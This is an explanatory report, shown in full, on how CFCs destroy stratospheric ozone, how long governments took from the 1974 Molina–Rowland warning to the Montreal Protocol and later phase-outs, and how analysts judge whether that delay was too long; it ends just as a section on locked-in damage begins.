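# How long it took to regulate CFCs, and what an earlier ban would have prevented

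## How CFCs destroy ozone, and why the damage arrives late

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that contain carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and cleaning solvents. In June 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, the region of the upper atmosphere that screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit the gases in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, and rich countries stopped most production only in 1996. How much harm a quicker ban would have prevented depends on how CFCs destroy ozone and how long they take to do it.

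### From the spray can to the stratosphere

Chemists made the first CFC in 1928. Refrigerators then used poisonous coolants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, so a non-poisonous one was a real improvement. CFCs also do not burn, have no smell or colour, and react with almost nothing at ground level, which made them suitable as propellants for hairspray too. According to *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, a 1995 history by the UN's weather and environment agencies, yearly releases of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, were insignificant in the 1950s and passed 700,000 tonnes by the early 1970s.

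The trouble is that a gas that reacts with nothing also has no way of leaving the air. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, went through the usual exits. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine. Rain dissolves others and carries them down. Nearly anything with a carbon–hydrogen bond oxidises. CFC-11 is colourless, hardly dissolves in water and has no hydrogen in it, so it escapes all of these. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found the gas in every air sample from a 1971 voyage between England and Antarctica, and the total in the atmosphere came to roughly as much as industry had ever made. (The missing hydrogen later gave chemists a way to design substitutes. HCFCs are close relatives of CFCs that do contain hydrogen, so much of what people release breaks down before it gets high enough to do harm.)

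CFCs accumulate in the lower atmosphere, and air movement slowly carries them up into the stratosphere, the layer between about 15 and 50 kilometres that holds some 90% of the world's ozone. CFC-11 absorbs only ultraviolet light with a wavelength below about 220 nanometres, and oxygen and ozone absorb that light long before it gets near the ground. A CFC molecule therefore has to rise to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the atmosphere and most of the ozone, before the light can split it and release a chlorine atom.

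Rowland notes that a CFC molecule released at the top of the atmosphere would last a few weeks at most. The average molecule survives for decades because only a tiny share of the gas is that high at any time. Air samples collected by balloon in 1975 showed CFC-11 thinning out with altitude in the stratosphere, just as Rowland and Molina had calculated the year before.

### One chlorine atom, many ozone molecules

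An ozone molecule is three oxygen atoms joined together (O₃), where ordinary oxygen has two (O₂). Ultraviolet light makes ozone all the time by splitting O₂ into single atoms, which then attach themselves to other O₂ molecules. Natural reactions also destroy it all the time, and the amount in the air is the balance between the two. Free chlorine (Cl) adds to the destruction in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

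ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). The ClO then reacts with a loose oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone. This reaction produces ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine atom, which can repeat the cycle. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. Explainers on the website of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, give a more cautious figure of "many thousands". At either rate, a small weight of CFCs can destroy a much larger weight of ozone.

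The cycle stalls now and then, when a chlorine atom reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride or ClO combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate. Chemists call these products reservoir gases because the chlorine they store cannot destroy ozone until it is released. Chlorine leaves the atmosphere permanently only when the air carrying it sinks back into the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out. NOAA's *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion* gives several years as the average time for air throughout the stratosphere to return to the lower atmosphere.

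Researchers in the 1970s knew this much, so they expected fairly mild damage in the short run. Stolarski recalls in *History of the study of atmospheric ozone* that the theory implied losses mostly around 40 kilometres up, where free oxygen atoms are plentiful but ozone is comparatively thin, and that by the mid-1980s total ozone would have fallen too little to distinguish from its natural variation.

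### Why Antarctica lost so much more

In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone levels over its Halley Bay station, measured in October, had dropped by 40%. Scientists measure the total ozone overhead in Dobson units. One hundred units would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure, and the world average is about 300. Halley Bay's October readings were 300 to 320 in the 1960s and below 200 in 1984.

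The models of the 1970s included reactions between gases but left out reactions on solid and liquid surfaces, which turn out to matter most over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex seals off the air above the continent, and the air inside gets extremely cold in the darkness. NOAA's *20 Questions* (2010) describes how, below about −78°C, water and nitric acid condense into thin clouds in the stratosphere, which normally has no clouds. The two reservoir gases react on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release their chlorine in forms that sunlight easily splits. Little more happens until the sun returns in late August, when ClO builds up to high levels within days.

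The clouds also worsen ozone loss by trapping nitric acid. This leaves the surrounding air short of nitrogen dioxide, which would otherwise convert the ClO back into chlorine nitrate.

The usual cycle needs loose oxygen atoms, and their scarcity in the lower polar stratosphere would normally limit ozone loss there. But once ClO is abundant, its molecules start pairing up. Sunlight breaks the pairs and frees both chlorine atoms, so the cycle can run without loose oxygen. Each turn converts two ozone molecules into three molecules of ordinary oxygen.

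On 23 August 1987, a research aircraft measured very high ClO inside the vortex but hardly any change in ozone. On 16 September, the ClO was still high and about two-thirds of the ozone had disappeared. Scientists call the depleted region the ozone hole and usually map it as the area with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone. It closes each year in November or December, when the vortex weakens and ozone-rich air moves in from outside.

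### Three sources of delay

Even if every factory had stopped making CFCs on the same day, ozone loss would have kept getting worse for some years and lasted for generations.

The damage arrives late partly because much of the gas escapes years after it is made. A spray can releases its CFCs within months of leaving the factory, but a refrigerator keeps its CFC until it leaks or someone scraps it, and insulating foam releases the gas slowly over years. The gas still held in equipment, foam and storage is known as the bank. NOAA's *Has the Montreal Protocol been successful in reducing ozone-depleting substances* lists the bank as one of two reasons why CFC-12 in the air kept rising until 2002, six years after rich countries stopped most production. A production ban doesn't remove the existing bank, so someone has to collect the gas and destroy it to keep it out of the air.

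Air takes about three years to get from the ground to the stratosphere over the middle latitudes, and about 5.2 years to reach the Antarctic stratosphere, according to NASA's *What is EESC*. The air in the ozone hole of October 1987 had therefore left the surface in about 1982. Rowland's measurements for the northern hemisphere show CFC-11 at 170 parts per trillion in 1979 and 250 in 1987, which suggests about 200 in 1982. When the 1987 hole opened, air with roughly a quarter more CFC-11 was already rising.

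The longest delay by far comes from how long the gases stay in the air. A gas's atmospheric lifetime is the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting amount once emissions stop. NASA lists lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. The share left after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*t*/lifetime</sup>, so about 37% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 released in 1975 are still in the air in 2026.

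Long lifetimes also mean that CFC concentrations can keep rising after a large cut in emissions. Natural processes remove about one fifty-second of the CFC-11 in the air each year. In the early 1980s, when the concentration was around 210 parts per trillion, that came to about 4 parts per trillion a year. The concentration was still rising by 10 a year, so emissions must have been adding about 14. Just to stop the rise, the world would have had to cut emissions by roughly 70%. This is a rough calculation from Rowland's figures, but a more careful model would not change the conclusion. Halving emissions, which is about what the first version of the Montreal Protocol aimed to do by the end of the century, would have left CFC-11 still increasing.

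Methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent that the treaty also covers, has declined much faster than CFCs. People released most of it soon after buying it, so little remained in products to escape later, and it lasts only about five years in the atmosphere. Its concentration peaked in 1992, and NOAA reports that it has fallen 99% since then.

The delays add up for a refrigerator built in 1975 with CFC-12 in its pipes and scrapped in 1990. The gas gets into the air in 1990 and reaches the Antarctic stratosphere around 1995. Half of it will still be in the atmosphere in about 2060. A ban in 1987 comes too late to affect that refrigerator, but a ban in 1974 would have meant filling it with something else. These delays are why the date of a CFC ban matters so much, and why the benefit of an earlier one is hard to see in any single year.

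### EESC and the 1980 benchmark

Researchers compare the stratosphere's ozone-destroying power at different dates using a standard single number called equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine, or EESC. It covers CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances, including carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform, HCFCs and the halons, which are bromine gases used in fire extinguishers.

To calculate equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine, researchers measure each gas at ground level and count the chlorine and bromine atoms that each one carries. They give bromine extra weight because a bromine atom destroys ozone about 60 times as efficiently as a chlorine atom, which is the "equivalent" part. They then shift the figures in time to allow for the gases' journey up to the stratosphere, and count only the share of each gas that has broken apart by the time it reaches a given place, which is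 the "effective" part. The result, in parts per billion or parts per trillion, differs from place to place because older air, like the air over the poles, has had longer to release its chlorine.

NASA uses 1980, before significant ozone loss, as its reference year. EESC was then about 2 parts per billion, and it peaked at 3.80 in 2000. Most of the literature treats the year EESC returns to its 1980 level as the recovery date.

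The 1980 benchmark is a convention. The air of 1980 already contained a good deal of industrial chlorine, and October ozone at Halley Bay had begun to fall in the late 1970s, so an estimate that counts only harm beyond the 1980 level will miss a little of what an early ban would have prevented.

Recovery dates can refer to either EESC or ozone itself. In the 2022 international assessment, EESC returns to its 1980 level around 2066 in the middle latitudes and about two decades later at the poles. For ozone's return to its 1980 level, the UN weather agency's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (WMO, 2025) gives 2040 for most of the world, 2045 for the Arctic and 2066 for the Antarctic. Ozone recovers sooner because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, and change the circulation that distributes it.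 The full 2026 assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year and may change these dates.

EESC is also a better measure than the ozone hole because it doesn't vary with the weather. The 2025 hole was small and short-lived. A year later, with almost the same amount of chlorine, an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of records. Comparing only those two holes would wrongly suggest that the treaty had stopped working. NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 peak.

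### From less ozone to more ultraviolet

Ozone loss harms people by letting more ultraviolet light reach the ground. Ozone and oxygen together block all ultraviolet wavelengths below 290 nanometres, while those above 320 mostly get through however much ozone there is. Ozone blocks only part of the UV-B in between, so when ozone thins, more UV-B gets through and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

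Ozone loss can greatly increase UV-B radiation. Rowland cites South Pole measurements from 1991–92 in which a 50% drop in ozone coincided with a 150% rise in UV-B. On 26 October 1993, a station on the Antarctic Peninsula recorded UV-B 25% stronger than on San Diego's most intense day of that year.

Hardly anyone lives under the ozone hole, though, so most of the human illness must come from the smaller losses over populated places. By 1995, losses over the northern temperate zone had reached nearly 10% in winter and spring, and about 5% in summer and autumn, when people are outdoors and the sun is strong. There is much less evidence on ultraviolet in these places. Rowland pointed out that nobody had kept precise, well-calibrated records of ultraviolet light over several decades, so no one could compare UV-B in the 1990s with UV-B in the 1960s. Estimates of how much extra ultraviolet people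 have received since then are therefore calculated from ozone measurements.

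## The dates, and how long the delay was

The delay in regulating CFCs can be accurately dated at anywhere from a little over two years to more than 35, depending on which of several events counts as the warning and which as the ban. Governments took some steps in between, such as banning most CFC spray cans in a few countries.

### From a trace gas to a warning

Lovelock first found CFC-11 in the air near his home in western Ireland, even when the wind blew in off the Atlantic. He published the results of the 1971 voyage in 1973. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues date the first warning to April 1971, when Lovelock reported that CFCs were building up, in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*. That date seems too early for a warning, because although Lovelock had shown that the gas spread everywhere and lasted, nobody had connected it with ozone, and chemists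 thought it might be useful for tracing the movement of air.

The connection also depended on the discovery that chlorine could destroy ozone in a repeating cycle, which Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out in 1973. They were thinking about volcanoes and the space shuttle, according to the American Institute of Physics news report *Nobel Chemistry Prize Gives a Stratospheric Boost to Atmospheric Scientists* (1995). Rowland had heard about Lovelock's measurements in 1972, and Molina joined Rowland's laboratory the following year. They sent their paper on CFCs to *Nature* in late January 1974, and it came out on 28 June.

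Rowland (1987) recalled that hardly anyone noticed until September, when the American Chemical Society held a press conference at its annual meeting. He and Molina brought five copies of a 150-page report with the full calculations, and had to hand out about 250 more within a few weeks. Science News published *Freon* (1974) on 21 September. In late October the US National Academy of Sciences hurriedly set up a five-member panel, which included Rowland, to judge how urgent the problem was.

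Accounts differ on what the two chemists asked for. In *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, Rowland (2006) remembered recommending a worldwide ban on making and releasing CFCs. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) describes a narrower request at the September meeting, for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hairspray. People acted on the narrower version. In November the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, petitioned the US consumer safety regulator for an immediate ban on CFC spray cans. According to ELR's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975), the petition cited a Harvard prediction that the ozone layer would shrink by 10% within 15 years if CFC use continued at the same rate.

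### Boycotts and spray bans

Shoppers and companies acted before governments did. Andersen and colleagues list several events from 1975. In February, an episode of the American sitcom *All in the Family* told viewers that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer. In June, S. C. Johnson announced that it would remove CFCs from its sprays, and three more large firms followed in July. Oregon also passed a ban in June, to take effect in 1977, and New York began requiring warning labels in August.

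The US government first assessed the problem at about the same time. In January 1975 it set up a group of officials from the main research and regulatory agencies, the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975), which reported in June that CFC releases were a "legitimate cause for concern". The task force wanted regulators to start writing rules if the National Academy of Sciences, whose longer study was due within a year, reached the same conclusion. It thought restrictions could reasonably take effect by January 1978.

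These restrictions covered much more than sprays. Unless new evidence removed the concern, the task force wanted to allow CFC-11 and CFC-12 only for refilling existing refrigerators and air conditioners, and in closed systems that released nothing into the air. Rich countries did not have restrictions this strict until 1996.

DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, ran a nearly full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* on 30 June 1975. The company promised to stop making any compounds that reputable evidence showed to be harmful, and argued that no significant effect would occur in the three years the research would take. *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (Lubkin, 1975) describes both the advertisement and the government's plans. In the summer of 1975, a leading manufacturer and the government's advisers were both talking about 1978 as the date by which the matter could be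 settled.

In October 1975, Veerabhadran Ramanathan, a scientist at NASA, published a calculation that CFCs in the lower atmosphere warm the planet by trapping heat that would otherwise escape to space. This was a second reason to control the gases, but the campaigns and regulations of the 1970s were about ozone.

In October 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed phasing out CFC sprays. The national ban followed in 1978 and covered most cosmetic, household and food sprays, with exceptions such as asthma inhalers. Sweden announced a ban in December 1977, to take effect in 1979, and Canada and Norway also acted. Every account includes these four countries. Andersen and colleagues also list 1978 bans in the Netherlands and Taiwan and mention restrictions in Denmark and Japan, which Rowland leaves out.

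These bans were significant because sprays were the largest single use of CFCs. Lubkin attributes half of all CFC-11 and CFC-12 use to sprays and another quarter to refrigeration. Willi and colleagues attribute about 58% of CFC sales in 1976 to cosmetic and convenience sprays. The United States used about half of the world's CFCs, mostly in sprays. Rowland estimates that the bans in his four countries covered about a third of all world use. If so, between a third and two-fifths of the world's spray use was still legal, as were nearly all other uses.

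Most of Western Europe took milder measures. The German and Swiss spray industries agreed in 1977 to cut their CFC use by 30% from the 1976 level by 1979. In 1980 the European Community agreed not to increase its capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, and called for a 30% cut in spray use by 1982, according to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, the text of a 1995 UN history. A capacity limit does not reduce production, and a plant with spare capacity can raise its output for years without breaking the limit.

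### From a research plan to a convention

The international negotiations were much slower. The World Meteorological Organization issued a statement on the danger in 1975. In March 1977 representatives of 32 countries met in Washington and adopted a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, whose 21 points were all about research. They accepted that there might be a problem, but nobody yet knew its size. Legal and technical experts first met to draft a treaty in January 1982 and took three years to finish it.

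The result was the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which the *1987 Montreal Protocol Final Act* (1987) from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, dates to 22 March 1985. Countries promised to protect people and the environment from ozone loss and to share research, but the convention did not require them to cut CFC production. It did commit them to work towards a protocol, a further agreement with concrete measures.

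The ozone hole paper came out about two months later, in May 1985. In it, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported the fall in October ozone over Halley Bay and suggested that CFCs were the cause. Shigeru Chubachi had already reported in 1984 that Japan's Syowa station in Antarctica was measuring unusually little ozone, as Andersen and colleagues note. But it was the British paper that governments reacted to.

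Governments had agreed on the convention, and on the plan to add a protocol, before the ozone hole became public knowledge. The discovery made an existing negotiation more urgent.

### What governments agreed in Montreal

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the day it opened for signature. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) contains the treaty's original text.

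The treaty covered two groups of substances, five CFCs (numbers 11, 12, 113, 114 and 115) and three halons (numbers 1211, 1301 and 2402). Each substance had an ozone depleting potential, the damage a kilogram does to the ozone layer compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. The potentials ranged from 0.6 to 1.0 for the CFCs and from 3 to 10 for the halons. A country multiplied its tonnage of each substance by its potential, and the treaty limited the total for each group. A country could therefore give up ten tonnes of CFC-113, a solvent with a potential of 0.8, and use eight more tonnes of CFC-12 in refrigerators, but it could not trade CFCs against halons.

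The main limits applied to consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. For CFCs there were three steps, all measured against 1986:

- From 1 July 1989, consumption could not exceed the 1986 level.
- From 1 July 1993, it could not exceed 80% of that level.
- From 1 July 1998, it could not exceed 50%.

Countries could cancel the last step only by a two-thirds vote, and only if the countries in favour also accounted for two-thirds of consumption. Halons got a freeze at the 1986 level from 1992 and no cuts at all. (Other accounts sometimes round the dates. NOAA's history puts the two CFC cuts at the end of 1994 and the end of 1999.)

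The limits on production were looser. A country could make up to 110% of its 1986 output during the freeze and 65% in the last stage, so long as the extra went to developing countries or replaced production at another country's plant. Countries already building CFC factories could, on certain conditions, count the future output toward their 1986 total.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could take each step ten years later, with the freeze beginning in 1999 and the 50% cut in 2008. Until the freeze, their consumption could grow to 0.3 kilograms per person. Their baseline would be their average use in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower.

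The treaty did not restrict carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform or the HCFCs, and it did not require anyone to recover the CFCs in existing refrigerators and foam. Even the 50% cut was too small to stop CFC-11 from increasing in the air.

The treaty included a process for changing its own terms. It required experts to review the science, technology and costs from 1990 and at least every four years after that. If the members then failed to agree unanimously on deeper cuts in the listed substances, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of consumption could impose the cuts on all of them. Members also had to stop importing the listed substances from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, which gave other countries a reason to join.

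The Montreal Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed. It needed at least eleven ratifications from countries that together used two-thirds of the world's controlled substances. The United States had ratified in April 1988, and Britain and the European Community did so on 16 December, about two weeks before it took effect.

### London, Copenhagen and the end of production

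In London in 1990, the parties used the review to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline forward to the start of 1996. NOAA's history and the original treaty give the following dates for rich countries.

| Substance | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 50% cut from July 1998 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
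| Halons | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |
| HCFCs | No limit | No limit | End by 2030 |

One of the London provisions allows countries 150% of their 1986 level of CFCs between July 1991 and December 1992, according to the text in the Marine Mammal Commission's collection of treaties. The yearly rate is the same as before, because the period lasts eighteen months while the parties move the accounting year from July to January.

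Developing countries kept their ten-year grace period, which ran from the London deadline of 2000 rather than the 1996 deadline. So they had to end CFC production by 2010, fourteen years after rich countries did.

### Thirteen years, twenty-one, or two

The table gives the number of years between each possible start and each possible end.

| Counting from | Treaty signed (September 1987) | Treaty in force (January 1989) | Phase-out in rich countries (January 1996) | Phase-out everywhere (January 2010) |
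|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelock's first report (April 1971) | 16.4 | 17.7 | 24.7 | 38.7 |
| Molina and Rowland's paper (June 1974) | 13.2 | 14.5 | 21.5 | 35.5 |
| US task force report (June 1975) | 12.3 | 13.5 | 20.5 | 34.5 |
| Ozone hole paper (May 1985) | 2.3 | 3.6 | 10.6 | 24.6 |

The 1971 start date is the hardest to defend. Lovelock's first report showed only that a seemingly harmless gas was in the air, so governments had no reason to ban it.

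The delay is usually counted from June 1974. The US task force also chose that date, and its report opens by dating the first scientific concern to the paper in *Nature*. Anyone reading that paper could see what the danger was, which gases were responsible and roughly how long they would last. The objection to this date is that the paper was a calculation. According to Lubkin, nobody had yet published a measurement of any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. Few governments would ban an industry's main product on the strength of one paper. Counting from the press conference three months later would answer the objection that hardly anyone had read the paper, but it would barely change the total.

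Counting the delay from June 1975 answers most of the objection that the 1974 paper was too thin a basis for regulation. By then, several groups had independently repeated the calculation and agreed to within about a factor of two, balloon measurements had found CFCs in the stratosphere, and a government body had concluded that restrictions looked necessary. The later start shortens the delay by only a year, leaving twelve years before the treaty.

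The case for counting from 1985 is that nobody had seen the ozone layer lose a significant amount of ozone before then. Willi and colleagues note that scientists in the 1970s expected noticeable losses only in the middle of the 21st century, and only if emissions continued. Governments acted quickly after the first clear observation of harm. They were even quicker than the table suggests, because the cause was still in dispute. The research flight that tied the missing ozone to chlorine monoxide took place on 16 September 1987, the day the treaty opened for signature.

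Counting the delay from 1985 leaves out the years when acting would have done the most good. Scientists had explained ten years earlier why waiting to observe ozone loss was a bad plan. The task force estimated that ozone would have to fall by 5 to 10% for several years before anyone could tell the loss from natural variation. It also calculated that ozone would keep falling for about a decade after all releases stopped, and might need a century or more to recover. Lubkin reports that a National Academy panel also warned in July 1975 that by the time anyone measured a reduction directly, it would be too late to avoid worse long-term effects.

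The end date is also debatable. The signing in September 1987 was the political decision, and some companies began to cut back before the treaty took effect. But the agreement allowed half of all CFC consumption to continue indefinitely, and the first cut was nearly six years away. January 1996 is a better end date for measuring the effect on the atmosphere, because the countries that had made and used most of the CFCs stopped nearly all production then. Only the 2010 date covers the whole world, but it is less useful for measuring the original delay because developing countries accounted for under 5% of use in the mid-1970s.

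The delay could also arguably be said to end in 1978, when the United States banned most CFC sprays. By that count, the country with the largest CFC industry took about four years to restrict its largest use of CFCs. This is fair for American spray cans, but not for refrigeration, foam and solvents, or for the countries that kept making CFC sprays.

The 21 years from the 1974 paper to the phase-out in rich countries is the most useful figure for calculating harm. The 13 years from the paper to the treaty is a better measure of how long governments took to agree. Neither figure reflects how much CFC people released during those years.

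### What emissions did in the meantime

Rowland estimated that CFC use grew by about 10% a year from 1950 to 1975. The task force put 1973 world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, excluding the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, at 1.7 billion pounds, or about 770,000 tonnes. That was 11% more than in 1972, so the market showed no sign of slowing on its own.

Andersen and colleagues show that emissions of ozone-depleting substances stopped growing in 1975 and stayed roughly flat until 1984. Spray use kept falling, but producers made up for the lost sales by promoting other uses, such as CFC-113 for cleaning electronics and aerospace parts. Total emissions rose quickly again from 1985 to 1987.

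AIP's report has commercial production constant at about a million tons a year from 1974 to 1990. This does not exactly match the emissions figures after 1984. Some difference is to be expected, because AIP gives a round number for production, while the emissions figures cover several gases, weighted by the chlorine they carry. In both, the growth of the early 1970s ended, but no real decline followed.

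The boycotts and bans achieved quite a lot by this measure. Another twelve years of 10% growth would have tripled yearly emissions by 1987. Growth would probably have slowed, making the actual reduction smaller, but it was still large and came before any treaty. The harm from the remaining delay therefore has to be calculated from flat emissions, which were lower than the rapid growth people in 1974 had reason to expect would have produced.

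Even level emissions harmed the ozone layer, because CFCs last so long in the atmosphere. Rowland's air samples show CFC-11 rising by roughly as much between 1979 and 1987 as it had between 1971 and 1979. The move away from sprays also hid part of the problem. Where slow-leaking uses such as refrigerators and foam replaced sprays, emissions could stay level while the amount of CFCs still held in products grew.

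By a rough calculation, industry made more CFCs between the 1974 warning and the 1987 treaty than in all the years before the warning. When production grows by 10% a year, everything made so far adds up to about eleven times the latest year's output. Production stayed at about the 1974 rate for the thirteen years between the warning and the treaty, which added about thirteen times the 1974 output.

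## Ways to judge whether the regulation was too slow

Analysts have judged the delay in regulating CFCs in four ways. They have compared it with the time taken to regulate other hazards, such as asbestos, which took a century, whereas the CFC treaty came thirteen years after the warning. They have also added up the damage that became unavoidable during the wait, asked what a sensible government would have done with the evidence it had, and weighed the costs and benefits with hindsight. People who agree on every date can still reach opposite verdicts if they use different methods.

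### How long other hazards took

The best-known comparison with other hazards is *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 by the European Environment Agency, an EU body that supplies governments with environmental information. The Agency commissioned fourteen histories of hazards and asked every author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what the costs and benefits were, and what later decision-makers could learn. Joe Farman, one of the three scientists who reported the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs and related gases. The Agency states that most of its authors had taken part in the events they describe.

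Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001) date the first warning about radiation to 1896, about asbestos to 1898 and about CFCs to 1974. The asbestos warning came from Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, who reported that the dust was made of sharp, glass-like particles and injured people who breathed it. Britain decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, when about 3,000 people a year there were dying from asbestos.

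The Agency's volume gives enough dates for a rough comparison.

| Hazard | Early warning | Later action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, factory inspector's report | 1998, British decision to ban white asbestos | 100 years |
| X-rays and radioactive materials | 1896, first reported injuries | 1950s, international principle that each use needs a justification | About 60 years |
| PCBs, a group of long-lived industrial chemicals | 1937, animal tests | 1970s, government controls | 33 years or more |
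| DES, a synthetic hormone given to pregnant women | 1953, trials in which it failed to work and did harm | Bans in various countries | 20–30 years |
| CFCs | June 1974, Molina and Rowland's paper | September 1987 treaty; January 1996 phase-out in rich countries | About 13 or 21½ years |

Governments look fairly quick on CFCs by this measure, but the rows don't match very well. The asbestos row ends with a ban, while the radiation row ends with a principle, because doctors need X-rays and nobody banned them. The warnings also differ in quality. Deane's evidence came from a microscope and some sick workers, while Molina and Rowland had a worked-out mechanism that other groups confirmed within a year. The Agency's editors accept that long delays are less surprising before the 1970s, because governments had no explicit idea of precaution to apply then. Asbestos regulation was also so slow that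 almost any decision looks prompt by comparison.

### Warnings that turned out wrong

A more serious limitation of the fourteen cases is that the Agency chose hazards whose effects scientists already understood well. Every warning in the book had proved right, so every delay looks like a mistake.

To say that waiting on CFCs was unreasonable, one would want to know how often warnings as well supported as Molina and Rowland's turn out to be wrong. Suppose scientists issue 100 such warnings, 30 prove right, and governments wait ten years on all of them. Waiting does harm in those 30 cases, but in the other 70 it does no damage and avoids a pointless ban. Few people write histories of disasters that didn't happen, so readers would mostly learn about the 30 harmful delays.

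The European Environment Agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that had proved unnecessary, and say that no suitable ones emerged. They mention the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the "millennium bug" as possible candidates, but don't decide whether either qualifies. The second volume of the Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) was meant to supply the missing examples.

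*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner, collects 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation or needless alarm. The chapter counts a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the activity did not pose that risk. It builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

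Four cases passed. In 1971 the US agriculture department had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did much less damage than it feared. In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, and for about twenty years American regulators approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food. A count of the chapter's full list gives this breakdown:

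| Hansen and Tickner's category | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real (ozone depletion is here) | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Someone raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. The list of 88 cases doesn't fully support this conclusion. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original study used questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as real. Even if every label is right, 32 cases are unsettled, and if all of them proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms. The list was also drawn from complaints by critics of regulation, so it can't show how often scientific warnings in general are wrong.

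Hansen and Tickner leave out eleven alarms because none led to regulation. That makes sense for measuring how often regulators overreact, but anyone judging a delay also needs to consider warnings on which governments were right not to act. The eleven include the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

The 1976 swine flu vaccination program shows the risk of judging a decision by how it turned out. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a strain that resembled the 1918 flu. New strains usually appeared late in one season and caused an epidemic in the next. Experts unanimously advised President Ford to go ahead with vaccination, and about 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came. By mid-December there were reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, with six deaths,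 and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner still think it is far from obvious that the decision was wrong, given what the experts knew. If that is fair to Ford, the same standard applies to CFCs. Banning spray cans in 1975 would have been defensible even if the chlorine theory had later proved wrong, and a government that waited was not unreasonable just because the theory proved right.

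Another possible false alarm is much more closely related to CFCs. In the early 1970s Paul Crutzen and others warned that nitrogen compounds from human activities, mainly high-flying supersonic aircraft, could reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Morris, in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (2021), recounts that the US transport department paid for a large assessment, which reported in 1974 that the effects might be serious and recommended more research. The case isn't among the 88, and it would probably fail Hansen and Tickner's test because they don't count further study as regulation. It is better described as an untested alarm, since airlines never flew the large fleets the prediction concerned. Waiting also carried little risk, because the aircraft mostly did not exist yet, whereas companies were already making and selling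 CFCs on a huge scale.

### Damage that waiting locks in

One way to judge a delay is to count the harm that each year of waiting makes unavoidable. This requires estimating how much of the substance people released during the delay, how long it lasts, and how the harm grows with the amount. Counting only the years treats a year's delay as equally serious for every hazard.

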